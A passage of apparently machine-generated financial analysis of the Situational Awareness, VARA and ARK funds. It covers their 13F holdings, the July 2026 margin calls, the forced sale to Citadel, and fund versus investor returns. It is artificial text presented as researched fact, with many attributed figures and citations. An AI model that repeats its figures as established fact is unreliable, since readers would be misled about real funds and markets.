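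By the end of June almost all of the puts were gone, and most of the portfolio was in memory stocks. The fund held $5.7 billion of SanDisk and $5.6 billion of Micron, together about 55% of its reported holdings, according to Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP*. Much of the increase in the value of these stakes came from rising prices, since a SanDisk share was worth about 3.6 times as much as in March. But the fund had also bought 4.8 million Micron shares, when three months earlier it held fewer than 20,000.

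In March the fund reported $5.3 billion of shares and calls and $8.5 billion of puts. Three months later it reported about $20 billion of shares and calls and hardly any puts. The total rose by 48%, but the portfolio went from being heavily hedged to depending on AI infrastructure shares continuing to rise. The fund may have had other hedges that the form omits, but its short positions in software companies provided little protection in July.

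Outsiders couldn't have used the June form as a warning, because the fund filed it on 14 August, after margin calls had forced it to sell most of the shares.

### How readers have misinterpreted the forms

13F filings show a fund's holdings on only four days a year, but people tend to treat each filing as a description of the whole quarter. The fund held puts on Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and other chip companies in September 2025 but not in December. Residual Research concluded that the fund had removed its protection and moved to "max-conviction positioning". By the end of March, the fund had far more puts than before.

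Residual Research also described the Intel calls as the fund's signature trade and inferred from the unchanged number of shares that the fund had left them untouched for four quarters. But the forms would look identical if the fund had replaced expiring calls with later ones on the same number of shares. The next filing showed no Intel calls and listed puts on 3.6 million Intel shares instead.

Data websites introduce errors of their own. Equibles lists Nvidia, at $1.57 billion, among the positions the fund "fully exited" between March and June. Nearly all of that was puts and only about $500,000 was shares, so the fund had ended a bet against Nvidia rather than sold a large shareholding. The same page labels VanEck's semiconductor ETF as an Africa fund.

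Two sites disagree about whether the fund bought or sold CoreWeave that quarter. HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP* counts only shares, which rose from 7.2 million to 7.5 million. Equibles included calls on another 1.8 million shares in its March figure, so it reports a reduction. Neither "bought" nor "sold" fits well, because the fund probably exchanged some options for shares or let them expire.

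The March 2026 form also appears under two names, Situational Awareness LP and Situational Awareness Partners LP. Both listings cover the same $13.7 billion portfolio, so adding them would wrongly give a total of $27 billion.

These mistakes can be expensive for people who copy the trades. In May, *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, 2026) offered a calculator for approximating the current portfolio from the March holdings. A reader who copied the result would have bought almost no Micron, because the fund had reported very few shares and more puts than calls on the company. Within six weeks, Micron was one of the fund's two largest holdings.

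### VARA's portfolio and the overlap

VARA held more companies and much larger ones. Its biggest positions in March 2026, counting shares and options together, were Nvidia at $3.4 billion, Alphabet at $2.3 billion, Amazon at $2.1 billion and the chip manufacturer TSMC at $1.6 billion, according to Equibles. It also held smaller infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave, Lumentum and the cloud provider Nebius.

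Like Situational Awareness, VARA moved from power producers towards data storage. It cut its holdings in Constellation, Vistra, Talen and NRG by 62% to 85% in the last quarter of 2025, Blarkad reports. By March it had sold its remaining Constellation and Vistra shares, opened a $350 million position in Western Digital and increased its Seagate holding about tenfold. The two firms may have reached these decisions separately, since anyone watching AI companies compete for memory in early 2026 had reason to buy shares in the companies that made it.

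Both funds held 15 of the same common stocks at the end of March. These made up about 93% of Situational Awareness's disclosed shares by value but about 27% of VARA's, according to Hedgeweek. They included Bloom, CoreWeave, IREN, Applied Digital, Core Scientific and Riot. SanDisk must have been another, because it made up 19% of Situational Awareness's disclosed shares by value, and the overlap couldn't have exceeded 81% without it.

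The percentages differ so much because VARA's stock portfolio was about twice as large and more varied. Situational Awareness had roughly $3.6 billion in the companies both funds held, and VARA had $2.3 billion. Several of these companies were small enough that heavy selling by one fund could lower the value of the other's shares, so trouble at Situational Awareness could hurt VARA even if VARA managed its own borrowing carefully.

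But the 93% figure overstates the similarity between the two strategies because it does not account for options. Situational Awareness held $1.6 billion of puts on Nvidia in March, when Nvidia was VARA's largest position. If VARA's position was mostly calls, as it was by September, the two funds were betting in opposite directions on the most important AI stock.

VARA's options positions have since become much larger. On 30 September 2026 it reported calls on $5.1 billion of Amazon shares, $4.6 billion each of Nvidia and Alphabet, $3.1 billion of Meta and $1.9 billion of Micron, according to HoldingsIntel. The Amazon calls were 10.4% of its 13F total, which implies a total of about $49 billion. VARA managed $26.4 billion at the end of June and its main fund lost 44% in July, so without new money the firm would have had about $15 billion. Its 13F total was therefore probably more than three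 times what it managed.

Those calls suggest VARA now relies more on the big technology companies than on their suppliers. It cut its Bloom shares by 60% in the same quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI equipment, so they could do well even if competition lowered memory and electricity prices.

### ARK's funds

ARK's ETFs are much easier to examine. They don't bet through short positions or heavy borrowing, so the holdings ARK publishes daily are close to the whole portfolio. The ARK Innovation ETF buys across all five of the firm's technology platforms. ARK's other funds specialise in areas such as robotics and self-driving vehicles, the internet, genomics, financial technology and space.

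These holdings follow only loosely from ARK's forecast of 7.3% world growth. Tesla, for years the best-known holding in the Innovation ETF, fits best, because the forecast relies heavily on robotaxis and later on humanoid robots. The genomics and cryptocurrency companies have a much weaker connection. Winton gives no estimate of how much either field would add to GDP, and a gene-editing company could make its shareholders rich even if the world economy grew at 3%.

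ARK also bought shares in many of these companies long before its 2024 forecast of 7% growth, and it has held Tesla since its own early years. The portfolio and the forecast are better understood as results of the same belief in disruptive technology. The forecast also did not lead ARK to the shares that gained most from the first years of the AI boom. The Innovation ETF sold its Nvidia shares in January 2023, just before demand for AI chips took off.

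The two hedge funds' holdings follow more closely from their written arguments. Aschenbrenner argued that electricity, memory and computing capacity would run short, and nearly every company in his fund's filings supplies one of the three.

### The portfolio that Situational Awareness rebuilt

Situational Awareness returned to the stock market in September 2026, after the forced sale in July. Its 13F for 30 September lists nine positions worth $1.58 billion, down 92% from June. Reported holdings fell because the fund had sold its shares and most of its remaining assets were not reported on the form. The fund was up 88.5% after fees for the year to September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, mistook the fall in reported holdings for a 92% loss in the fund's value in 2026.

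The largest position was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. The fund also owned shares in three bitcoin miners, CleanSpark ($39 million), IREN ($21 million) and Bitdeer ($20 million), and $11 million of the energy developer Fermi. The remaining two-thirds of the total consisted of calls:

- Bloom Energy, on $389 million of shares
- Nebius, on $333 million
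- SanDisk, on $183 million
- the Roundhill Memory ETF, on roughly $140 million

The fund had reported $457 million of SharonAI shares in June, so SharonAI may not have been a new investment. The fund may have kept the shares through the July sale, or sold them and bought them back.

The other positions were changing quickly. *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (International Business Times, 2026) reported on 11 September that the fund had begun buying options on AMD, Bloom and CoreWeave. Less than three weeks later, only the Bloom options appeared on the form, so the fund had presumably closed its AMD and CoreWeave options.

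### Calls as leverage without a loan

Aschenbrenner says that the fund has stopped borrowing, but call options still let it gain from more shares than it could afford to buy. If prices fall, the fund can lose no more on the options than it paid for them, whereas it would still have to repay a loan in full.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants exposure to $500 million of shares that trade at $100 each. It could borrow $400 million and buy five million shares. Or it could buy calls on five million shares, which give it the right to buy them at $100 each. If the calls cost $10 per share, the fund spends $50 million and keeps $50 million in cash. Ignoring interest, the fund ends up with the following amounts when the calls expire.

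| Share price at expiry | With a $400 million loan | With calls |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | $250 million | $200 million |
| $100 | $100 million | $50 million |
| $90 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $70 | nothing, and it owes $50 million | $50 million |

Buying shares with a loan and buying call options both multiply the gain when shares rise by 30%. With a loan, the fund would face margin calls if the shares fell and might lose them before they could recover. The buyer of a call has paid in full, so it never faces a margin call.

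That protection is expensive. In the example, the fund with calls loses half its money if the share price stays the same, and makes a profit only if the price rises above $110 before expiry. Calls on volatile shares also cost more, and few shares are more volatile than those of Bloom or Nebius. An investor who is right about AI but early can hold shares bought without borrowed money for years, whereas an investor using calls has to keep buying new ones as the old ones expire.

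Notional value overstates a call's exposure to the share price. When a share trades near the option's fixed price, the call typically gains about 50 cents for each dollar the share rises. The fund's September calls covered about $1.0 billion of shares, so they may have behaved more like $500 million of shares. Beren (2026) points out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the true exposure can't be calculated because the options' fixed prices and expiry dates are missing.

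### October and the Anthropic listing

AI shares fell sharply in October. Hedgeweek reports that SharonAI fell 58% that month, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%, and that SharonAI fell another 11% in the first half of November. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $256 million on them in October, which is less than 3% of its roughly $10 billion. Its loss on the Nebius calls couldn't exceed what it had paid for them. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held any of these positions.

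Beren thinks the fund's retreat from Nebius and CoreWeave looks well timed because both stocks fell. But the fund didn't choose when to make most of its sales, and by the end of September it was betting on Nebius again.

Anthropic's stock market listing has since changed the portfolio more than any of these trades. Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that the fund held about 70% public shares and 30% private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. After July, the fund had held mostly private companies. Anthropic was the largest of these investments, and the listing turned that stake into public shares without the fund buying or selling anything.

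Anthropic probably makes up much of the 70%. If the fund still has around $10 billion, its public holdings are worth about $7 billion, while the ordinary shares on its September form were worth only $0.5 billion. The fund may have bought billions of dollars of other shares since then, but a large Anthropic stake is a simpler explanation. The fund would then depend heavily on one company, which is a different risk from its earlier dependence on borrowed money.

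Aschenbrenner says he may reduce the fund's exposure to Anthropic, though he remains very positive about its value at the listing price. Early shareholders often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, so the fund may not be able to sell its stake right away. The fund's next 13F, due by 16 February 2027, should include any Anthropic shares the fund still holds at the end of December. That would give outsiders their first official figure for the size of the stake.

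## The margin calls of July 2026 and the sale to Citadel

On Friday 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported that Situational Awareness had gained 439% in the first half of the year and invited investors to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The following Thursday, the fund sold most of its listed shares below the market price to Citadel, Ken Griffin's $71 billion hedge fund. Situational Awareness had eight employees at the time, four of whom worked on investments.

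### A month of falling prices

Investors spent July worrying that companies were putting too much money into AI infrastructure for too little return, and that borrowing was becoming more expensive. Semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002, as Roytburg (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Two memory makers, SanDisk and Micron, had made up more than half of the fund's reported holdings at the end of June. Zhao Ying of Wallstreetcn, who summarises the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of the episode, gives these figures for the whole month:

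| Company | Fall in July |
|---|---|
| SanDisk | almost 47% |
| Bloom Energy | 32% |
| Nebius | 31% |
| Micron | about 29% |
| TSMC | 15% |

Some of these shares had been even lower on the morning of 30 July, when Faber reported that Micron, Nebius, SanDisk and CoreWeave were all down more than 35% for the month.

Falls of this size would have cost the fund roughly $7 billion on the $20.2 billion of holdings in its June 13F. It lost at least $20 billion, so most of the loss probably came from positions that were not on the form. The fund owned shares in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, for example, and may have bought more shares with borrowed money during July. It had also bought flex options, which have customisable terms.

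The fund's short positions lost money too, because Adobe, AppLovin and Figma all rose. Unlike a long position, a short position grows as it loses money, so the bet gets bigger while the fund's capital shrinks. For example, if a fund shorts $10 million of Adobe and the price rises by 20%, it has lost $2 million and now has a $12 million short.

The fund had already sought more lenders while the shares it held were near their highs. Barclays turned it down because so much of its money was in one sector, according to *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a news agency report published by NDTV. In the week of 27 July, its existing lenders made a series of margin calls, and the fund began selling shares to meet them. Between 24 and 28 July, Nebius, Bloom, SanDisk and Core Scientific fell by 9% to 24%.

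### How a 30% fall doubles leverage

A simplified example shows why the trouble grew so quickly. A fund with 100 of capital puts 30 into private companies and uses the other 70, plus 140 in loans, to buy 210 of listed shares. Its total assets are 240, so its leverage is 2.4.

If the shares fall by 30%, they are worth 147. The fund still owes 140, so its capital drops from 100 to 37. Its assets are now 177, so its leverage has doubled to 4.8 without any new borrowing. Lenders usually want less leverage when prices are falling, and the shares these lenders hold as security are worth only 7 more than the loans. After a further 5% fall, the shares would be worth less than the loans.

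To bring its leverage back to 2.4, the fund has to sell shares worth 88, which is 60% of those it has left. If buyers will pay only 90% of the market price, each sale also reduces the fund's capital, so it has to sell 116 instead.

| Stage | Private stakes | Listed shares | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 210 | 140 | 100 | 2.4 |
| After a 30% fall | 30 | 147 | 140 | 37 | 4.8 |
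| After selling 88 at the market price | 30 | 59 | 52 | 37 | 2.4 |
| Or after selling 116 at a 10% discount | 30 | 31 | 36 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Or after selling all 147 at a 10% discount | 30 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 1.3 |

Selling everything at a 10% discount costs about 15, or 40% of the capital left after the fall. It also leaves the fund owing 8, with only private stakes to repay the debt.

The table leaves out any effect of the fund's sales on the price of the shares it kept. Situational Awareness held large stakes in some small companies, including 9.4% of Core Scientific at one point, so its sales probably lowered their prices. Lower prices reduced the value of its collateral, which led to more margin calls and more sales.

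### What rival traders could see

The fund's filings gave other traders a good idea of what it would have to sell. Its latest 13F at the time, which listed its holdings on 31 March, showed 6.5 million shares of Bloom worth $879 million and more than a million shares of SanDisk, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site. Traders could learn little about its Micron position from the filings, because the fund had bought nearly all of those shares since March.

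The banks' own reports also helped traders tell when the fund was in trouble. Prime brokers send clients daily summaries of their hedge fund customers' combined buying and selling. Zhao reports that in July these showed borrowing against technology shares falling steadily, which suggested that a large fund was being squeezed. Traders who suspected it was Situational Awareness shorted its known holdings, and trading in puts on those shares was unusually heavy.

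Crowding made the fund easier to attack. A trade is crowded when many investors own the same shares for similar reasons and so are likely to sell at the same time. Situational Awareness had many imitators. Shares in the solar company T1 Energy surged when the fund disclosed a stake, according to Barchart. This copying raised the value of the fund's holdings while prices were rising. But imitators who had borrowed to buy the shares could face margin calls themselves, and others had good reason to sell once they heard that the fund was selling.

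Aschenbrenner partly blamed short sellers for the losses. Bob Sloan, who runs the analytics firm S3 Partners, disagreed. His firm's data showed no sign of widespread "predatory trading" against the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. Since the start of the year, the number of shares sold short had risen by 122% at T1 Energy and 98% at IREN, but had fallen by 10% at SanDisk. The number was flat or down in about half of the fund's ten largest holdings, according to Wallstreetcn.

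Some of the short selling was a hedge rather than a bet on lower prices. CoreWeave and Core Scientific had both issued convertible bonds, which the owner can exchange for shares. Hedge funds often buy such bonds and short the shares to protect themselves against a fall in the share price. Sloan estimates that this hedging accounted for 30–40% of the short positions in the two companies. Short sellers had closed about two-thirds of their positions in CoreWeave since June, and they would have had to buy shares to do so.

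SanDisk is the best evidence for Sloan's view, because it was the fund's largest reported holding and lost almost half its value while short selling declined. His data are less useful for the last week of July, because they show changes since January, which could hide a few days of heavy short selling. They also don't directly include bets against a share made by buying puts. Short sellers probably made the final days worse, but the fund's concentration and borrowing had already put it in danger.

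### The attempt to sell Anthropic shares

By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to raise cash from its private investments, mainly a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion. It couldn't hold an open auction, because Anthropic had the right to approve any transfer of its shares. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund could approach only firms that already owned Anthropic shares. It approached the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, Michael Dell's family office and the New York investment firm XN, and they had 12 hours to decide.

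David Mann, whose family office owned Anthropic shares, got a call that afternoon asking whether he would buy some of the fund's Anthropic stake overnight. Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public, so Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell". Other well-known investors, including Steve Cohen and Daniel Loeb, soon heard about the offer. A fund that needs cash has to approach potential buyers, and some of them may tell people who can profit by selling before the fund does.

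Dina puts the discount at 20% and Zhao at 10%. If the fund offered $3.5 billion of shares, as Roytburg reports, a 20% discount would have cost it $700 million.

The sale almost certainly didn't happen, despite Dina's headline. Greenoaks' team worked through the night, Anthropic gave its approval, and the parties planned to close the deal at 8 a.m. on Thursday. Meanwhile Aschenbrenner was negotiating with Citadel, and that morning he told the other buyers he had found a better arrangement, which made some of them furious. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal* also reports that no sale took place, and Aschenbrenner's November letter still listed Anthropic as the fund's largest private investment.

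### The overnight sale to Citadel

Citadel approached the fund before the Anthropic talks began. One of its executives phoned Sven Khatri at Situational Awareness on Tuesday 28 July, according to Zhao. Reuters reporters Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen write that Griffin spoke to Aschenbrenner, then stayed up all night with senior colleagues working out what the fund owned and how easily Citadel could sell it. Two other trading firms, Millennium and Jane Street, also considered buying the portfolio. Jane Street was already an investor in the fund.

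The talks first covered all of the fund's liquid shares, then narrowed to the positions it had financed with loans. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep as much as he could because he expected prices to recover. The two sides signed at about 9:10 a.m. on Thursday 30 July, 20 minutes before the New York market opened. Roytburg reports that Citadel paid more than 10% below the market price. The fund used the money to repay its lenders.

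A single large sale avoided the problems of selling on the stock exchange, where each block of shares the fund sold would have lowered the price of the next and other traders would have sold ahead of it. Citadel took on the risk of further falls and charged for doing so. If the portfolio was worth $16 billion, the figure Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues give for the fund's listed shares, a 10% discount on all of it would have come to $1.6 billion, much less than the fund had already lost from falling prices.

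Griffin had made similar deals before. Citadel took over the energy positions of Amaranth Advisors, which had lost $6.4 billion on natural gas, and in 2007 it took over part of Sowood Capital's portfolio. On a podcast in June 2026, Griffin said that investors should stay focused on their worst case and ask whether they could tolerate the loss.

### The letter to investors

That evening, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. He took full responsibility and wrote that the fund had come "closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us", according to Sen and Saini (2026). He had tried to keep the portfolio within its risk limits, but this became harder as prices moved against the fund and buyers disappeared. He remained very optimistic about the fund's investments.

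The letter compares the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Even a bank with sound loans can fail if it has to sell them in a hurry. The comparison fits the last week of July fairly well, when traders sold the fund's holdings because they expected it to sell, which made the fund more likely to sell.

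A bank run can start from a false rumour, but Situational Awareness had already suffered large losses before other traders began to target it. Many of the fund's investors couldn't withdraw before September, so the pressure came from its lenders. A solvent bank can also borrow from the central bank until the panic passes. Hedge funds usually can't, so Situational Awareness needed a private buyer, and Citadel could set the price.

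Aschenbrenner said he had removed all leverage from the portfolio. NDTV reports that he promised to run the listed shares without leverage "while we draw the lessons from these developments". That wording left him free to borrow again later.

### How large the fund was and how much it borrowed

Estimates of the fund's peak size range from just over $30 billion to $45 billion. Dina (2026), in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*, writes that CNBC and the Wall Street Journal gave the higher figure, while the New York Times reported more than $30 billion of the fund's own money plus tens of billions in loans. Faber called it a $24 billion fund on 30 July, but that may have been an older figure.

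A 67% loss would leave $15 billion of $45 billion or $10 billion of $30 billion, depending on which starting figure is right.

| Size at the start of July | Loss at 67% | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

Most reports say the fund had about $10 billion left, which fits the lower figure. The $45 billion could include borrowed money or assets outside the main fund. Zhao mentions a total loss of about $35 billion, the difference between $45 billion and $10 billion. But that would be a 78% loss, well above the 67% Aschenbrenner reported.

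Accounts of the borrowing are just as hard to reconcile. Roytburg reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, which would put its leverage, the ratio of total assets to capital, at 4 to 5. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) puts it as high as 4. A fund with leverage of 4 loses all its capital if its assets fall by 25%, and most of Situational Awareness's largest holdings fell further. The higher figures therefore can't apply to the whole fund throughout July. They may apply to an earlier date or only to the listed shares.

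As a rough check, the fund's 67% loss implies that it held listed shares worth about twice its capital, if those shares fell by about a third and its private stakes kept their value. Losses on the software shorts would lower this estimate. The SEC has since subpoenaed four of the fund's banks for records of the loans, so better figures may eventually come out.

Reports also differ on how much the fund sold. Axios' *AI-focused hedge fund sells all of its stocks* (2026) and SpotGamma described a complete sale. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy's *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (2026) reported that Citadel bought only the part financed with loans and that the fund kept the rest. This account is more likely to be right because it gives more detail about the deal, and Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after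 big losses* also says that the remaining $10 billion included some listed shares.

### What Citadel did with the shares

The fund's former holdings rose on the day of the sale. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributed the rally to the removal of a forced seller. Traders no longer had to worry that the fund might have to sell billions of dollars of shares at any price, and anyone who had shorted the shares for that reason had to buy them back.

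Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July, one of its best months in years, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. Citadel owned the shares for only the last two trading days of the month, so much of its profit on the deal must have come from the discount and the immediate rebound.

Citadel made money by providing cash to a seller who couldn't wait, which didn't require an opinion about AGI, though some investors took the purchase as a sign that Griffin believed in AI shares. *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction."* (Bawa, 2026) reports, citing Griffin's letter to investors, that Citadel disposed of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks. The shares kept rising after Citadel had left.

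Situational Awareness missed much of this recovery because it no longer owned most of the shares. But keeping them with the same loans might only have postponed the crisis, because a fund with leverage of 2 or 3 would probably have faced new margin calls in the October sell-off.

### Why VARA avoided a forced sale

VARA owned many of the same companies and lost 44% in its main fund in July, but it survived without a sale like the one to Citadel. It doesn't publish how much it borrows, so its holdings are the best available evidence of why.

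VARA's portfolio was more varied, and the companies both funds owned made up a much smaller part of it. Its larger positions were in companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and TSMC, whose shares are much easier to sell than those of a bitcoin miner. TSMC's shares also fell only half as much in July as those of Bloom or Nebius. VARA buys only publicly traded shares, so it had no private stakes that would be hard to sell.

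Options may have mattered more because VARA used so many of them. The puts it held as insurance would have gained value when prices fell. Calls also behave very differently from loans in a falling market.

The fund in the earlier example has $100 million and spends half of it on calls covering $500 million of shares. At first the calls behave like about $250 million of shares, or 2.5 times the fund's capital. The share price then falls from $100 to $70. The calls might now be worth $5 million and gain only 10 cents for each dollar the shares rise, so they behave like $35 million of shares. The fund would have lost 45% of its money, but its exposure would have fallen to about 0.6 times what remains. The same 30% fall doubled the leverage of the simplified fund with loans.

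VARA's 44% loss is close to the one in this example, but that doesn't prove it lost the money the same way. It could instead have borrowed moderately and sold some shares early. If VARA relied on call options, the main danger was that they would expire before prices recovered.

### Whether the thesis or the financing failed

The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner's thesis could still be correct, because the expansion of chips, memory, data centres and power that he predicted is happening. On this reading, borrowing caused the disaster. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compares the fund to Archegos, an investment firm that had no theory about AGI and collapsed in 2021 when it couldn't meet margin calls on a few very large bets.

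The simplified fund gives a rough idea of how much of the loss came from borrowing. Without loans, it would have held 30 in private stakes and 70 in listed shares, and a 30% fall in the shares would have cost it 21. With loans, it lost 63, and selling all the shares at a 10% discount would have raised the loss to 78. The choice of shares therefore accounts for about a quarter of the final loss, and borrowing for the rest. Without loans, the fund could also have kept its shares for the August recovery.

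The borrowing was partly a result of the thesis. An investor who is sure that certain shares will multiply in value within a few years has a strong reason to borrow money to buy more of them. But a leveraged investor who considers only the final price can lose everything before the shares reach it. If a share falls by half and then triples, someone who bought it without loans gains 50%, but someone with leverage of 2 has nothing left after the fall, so Aschenbrenner would not have benefited from being right about 2028 if the fund had failed in 2026.

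The rebound is also weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because prices tend to recover when a forced seller leaves the market, whether or not the companies are good investments. Some of the fund's earlier gains may have come from the fund and its imitators bidding up prices with borrowed money. If so, the fall in July partly reversed a rise that had little to do with AI's progress.

Investors began selling in July because they weren't sure that spending on AI infrastructure would earn enough to justify its cost. That concern had nothing to do with loans, and the sale to Citadel didn't resolve it. Aschenbrenner's forecast of who would profit depends on whether the spending pays off. AI shares fell sharply again in October, when Situational Awareness was no longer a forced seller.

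## What the funds returned and what their investors earned

A fund's published return can differ a great deal from what its investors earned. After its July losses, Situational Awareness was still well ahead for 2026, but many of its investors weren't, because they had joined after most of the gains. Much the same thing had happened to investors in ARK's flagship fund in 2021.

### The reported returns

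Most of the figures below come from investor letters and people who had seen them. Residual Research's *Inside Situational Awareness LP’s Q4 2025 13F* gives the fund's result for the first half of 2025. Zhang's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* repeats a Wall Street Journal figure for the year to May 2026. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports VARA Fund Lost 33% During October AI Stock Retreat* (2026) covers VARA's latest results.

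| Fund | Period | Return | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | First half of 2025 | +47% | Residual Research |
| | All of 2025 | about +200% | With Intelligence |
| | January to May 2026 | about +270% | Zhang |
| | First half of 2026 | +439% | Hedgeweek |
| | July 2026 | −67% | Sen and Saini |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | Hedgeweek |
| | January to September 2026 | +88.5% | Hedgeweek |
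| VARA's AI Fund | 2025, from March | +113% | With Intelligence |
| | First half of 2026 | almost +200% | Hedgeweek |
| | July 2026 | −44% | Hedgeweek |
| | October 2026 | −33% | EconoTimes |
| | January to October 2026 | +13% | EconoTimes |

A gain of 439% turns $1 into $5.39, and a 65% loss then reduces that to about $1.89. The overall gain of 89% matches the 88.5% in Aschenbrenner's November letter. The July loss alone would have left $1.78, so the fund gained about 6% in August and September.

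The 2025 figures agree too. Varun lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of that year. Combined with the 47% gain for the first half, they give a gain of 205% for the year and imply that the fund lost about 12% in the first quarter. Residual Research also mentions unverified reports of a 100% gain in 2025, which can't be right if the quarterly figures are correct.

VARA was up almost 200% in June, and a 44% loss then reduced the gain to about 65%, as Bloomberg reported. Working backwards from October gives a gain of 69% at the end of September, so August and September were nearly flat. The 13% applies to Class C shares, and holders of other classes may have paid different fees.

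The arithmetic doesn't prove that the assets were worth what the funds reported. At the end of September, Situational Awareness held mostly private companies, whose values were estimates. Anthropic, its biggest private holding, has since sold shares at $83 in its stock market listing on 18 November, and they traded as low as $73.85 a week later, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026).

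The fund's latest reported return runs only through September, but that price gives some idea of how it did in November. Its stake was worth roughly $5 billion in the summer, when Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion. The company was aiming for about $1.4 trillion at the listing, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. If it got that, the stake was worth around $7 billion at $83 and $6.2 billion at $73.85. The fund was probably still ahead on Anthropic since July, though it may have included some of that gain in its returns through September. VARA's early November letter to investors included no estimate for that month.

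### One fund, two investors

Suppose one investor put $1 million into Situational Awareness on 1 January 2026 and another put in $1 million on 1 July.

| | 1 January | 30 June | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| January investor | $1 million | $5.39 million | $1.89 million |
| July investor | | $1 million | $0.35 million |

The fund's nine-month return is 88.5% whatever the July investor does. This is a time-weighted return, the return on money left in the fund throughout. It's the right way to judge the manager's investments because it ignores deposits and withdrawals, which the manager usually doesn't control.

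A dollar-weighted return measures how the investors did. It's the fixed rate of interest that would have turned their deposits, made on the same dates, into the amount they ended up with. These two investors put in $2 million and had about $2.24 million at the end of September. A bank account paying 5.6% a quarter would have left them with the same amount, so their dollar-weighted return was about 18% over the nine months.

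If the July investor had put in $5 million instead, the two would have invested $6 million and been left with $3.6 million. That is a combined loss of 39%, though the fund could still truthfully advertise a gain of 88.5%.

VARA's July investors did about as badly, with $1 million shrinking to about $380,000 by the end of October. After another bad month in October, VARA was down 62% from its June peak, compared with 65% for Situational Awareness by September. To return to its June value, Situational Awareness needs to gain 186% from its September level, and VARA about 165% from its October level.

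### What the average dollar earned

Situational Awareness was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, so only investors who had joined before its gain passed that level were ahead. The fund rose 90% in April and was up 270% for the year by the end of May. If the fund was flat in May, its gain on 1 April was about 95%, and someone who invested that day had roughly broken even by the end of September. Someone who invested on 1 May had lost money unless the fund nearly doubled that month.

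The average result depends on how much money arrived in the spring, which the fund hasn't disclosed. A rough estimate can start from a peak of about $30 billion at the end of June, which best fits the $10 billion left afterwards. The table assumes a flat May, no withdrawals in 2026 and no new money after June.

| Investors' money on 1 January | When the rest arrived | Total, old and new | Result by 30 September |
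|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | No new money | $5.6 billion | +88% |
| $4 billion | 1 April | $7.0 billion | +49% |
| $4 billion | 1 June | $9.8 billion | +7% |
| $2 billion | 1 April | $8.9 billion | +17% |
| $2 billion | 1 June | $15.2 billion | −31% |

I estimate the starting amount at about $4 billion. The fund reported $3.9 billion of shares at the end of December and also owned private stakes, though it may have borrowed to buy some of these holdings.

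Little money seems to have come in at the very end. With Intelligence put the fund at $20 billion in May, and June's gain, about 46% by the figures above, would have taken that to $29 billion without any deposits. The average dollar therefore probably earned between 7% and 49%, more likely in the upper half of that range. If late deposits pushed the peak well above $30 billion, the average dollar earned less.

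Jane Street, one of the fund's investors, reported results to its lenders that fit this pattern. It said the July losses had left its stake flat for the year but still up since it first invested, according to Fortune (2026). A stake held unchanged since January would have been up about 80%. Jane Street most likely added money during the spring, although it may also value the stake differently.

The earliest backers did far better than anyone who came later. Son notes that before July, the fund had gained more than 1,000% since it began. By the figures above, $1 million invested at the start of 2025 had become $16.4 million by the end of June 2026 and was still worth $5.7 million three months later. But the fund launched with only a few hundred million dollars, according to With Intelligence, so not much money earned that return.

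The average dollar in VARA probably did worse in 2026 than the average dollar in Situational Awareness. VARA's hedge fund had $1 billion of commitments three months after its launch and $15 billion by the following spring. Even if investors had paid in all $1 billion at launch, the fund's returns would have turned it into only about $4 billion by the end of April, so most of the money came later. Investors who were in the fund on 1 January had gained 13% by October, while those who joined on 1 May had lost about 41%. If the May investors supplied more than a quarter of the total, the average dollar lost money.

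### ARK's flagship fund

The ARK Innovation ETF has traded since October 2014, so its record covers both a boom and the aftermath. It gained about 153% in 2020, peaked in February 2021 and had fallen about 80% from that peak by the end of 2022. The returns below are approximate and include dividends.

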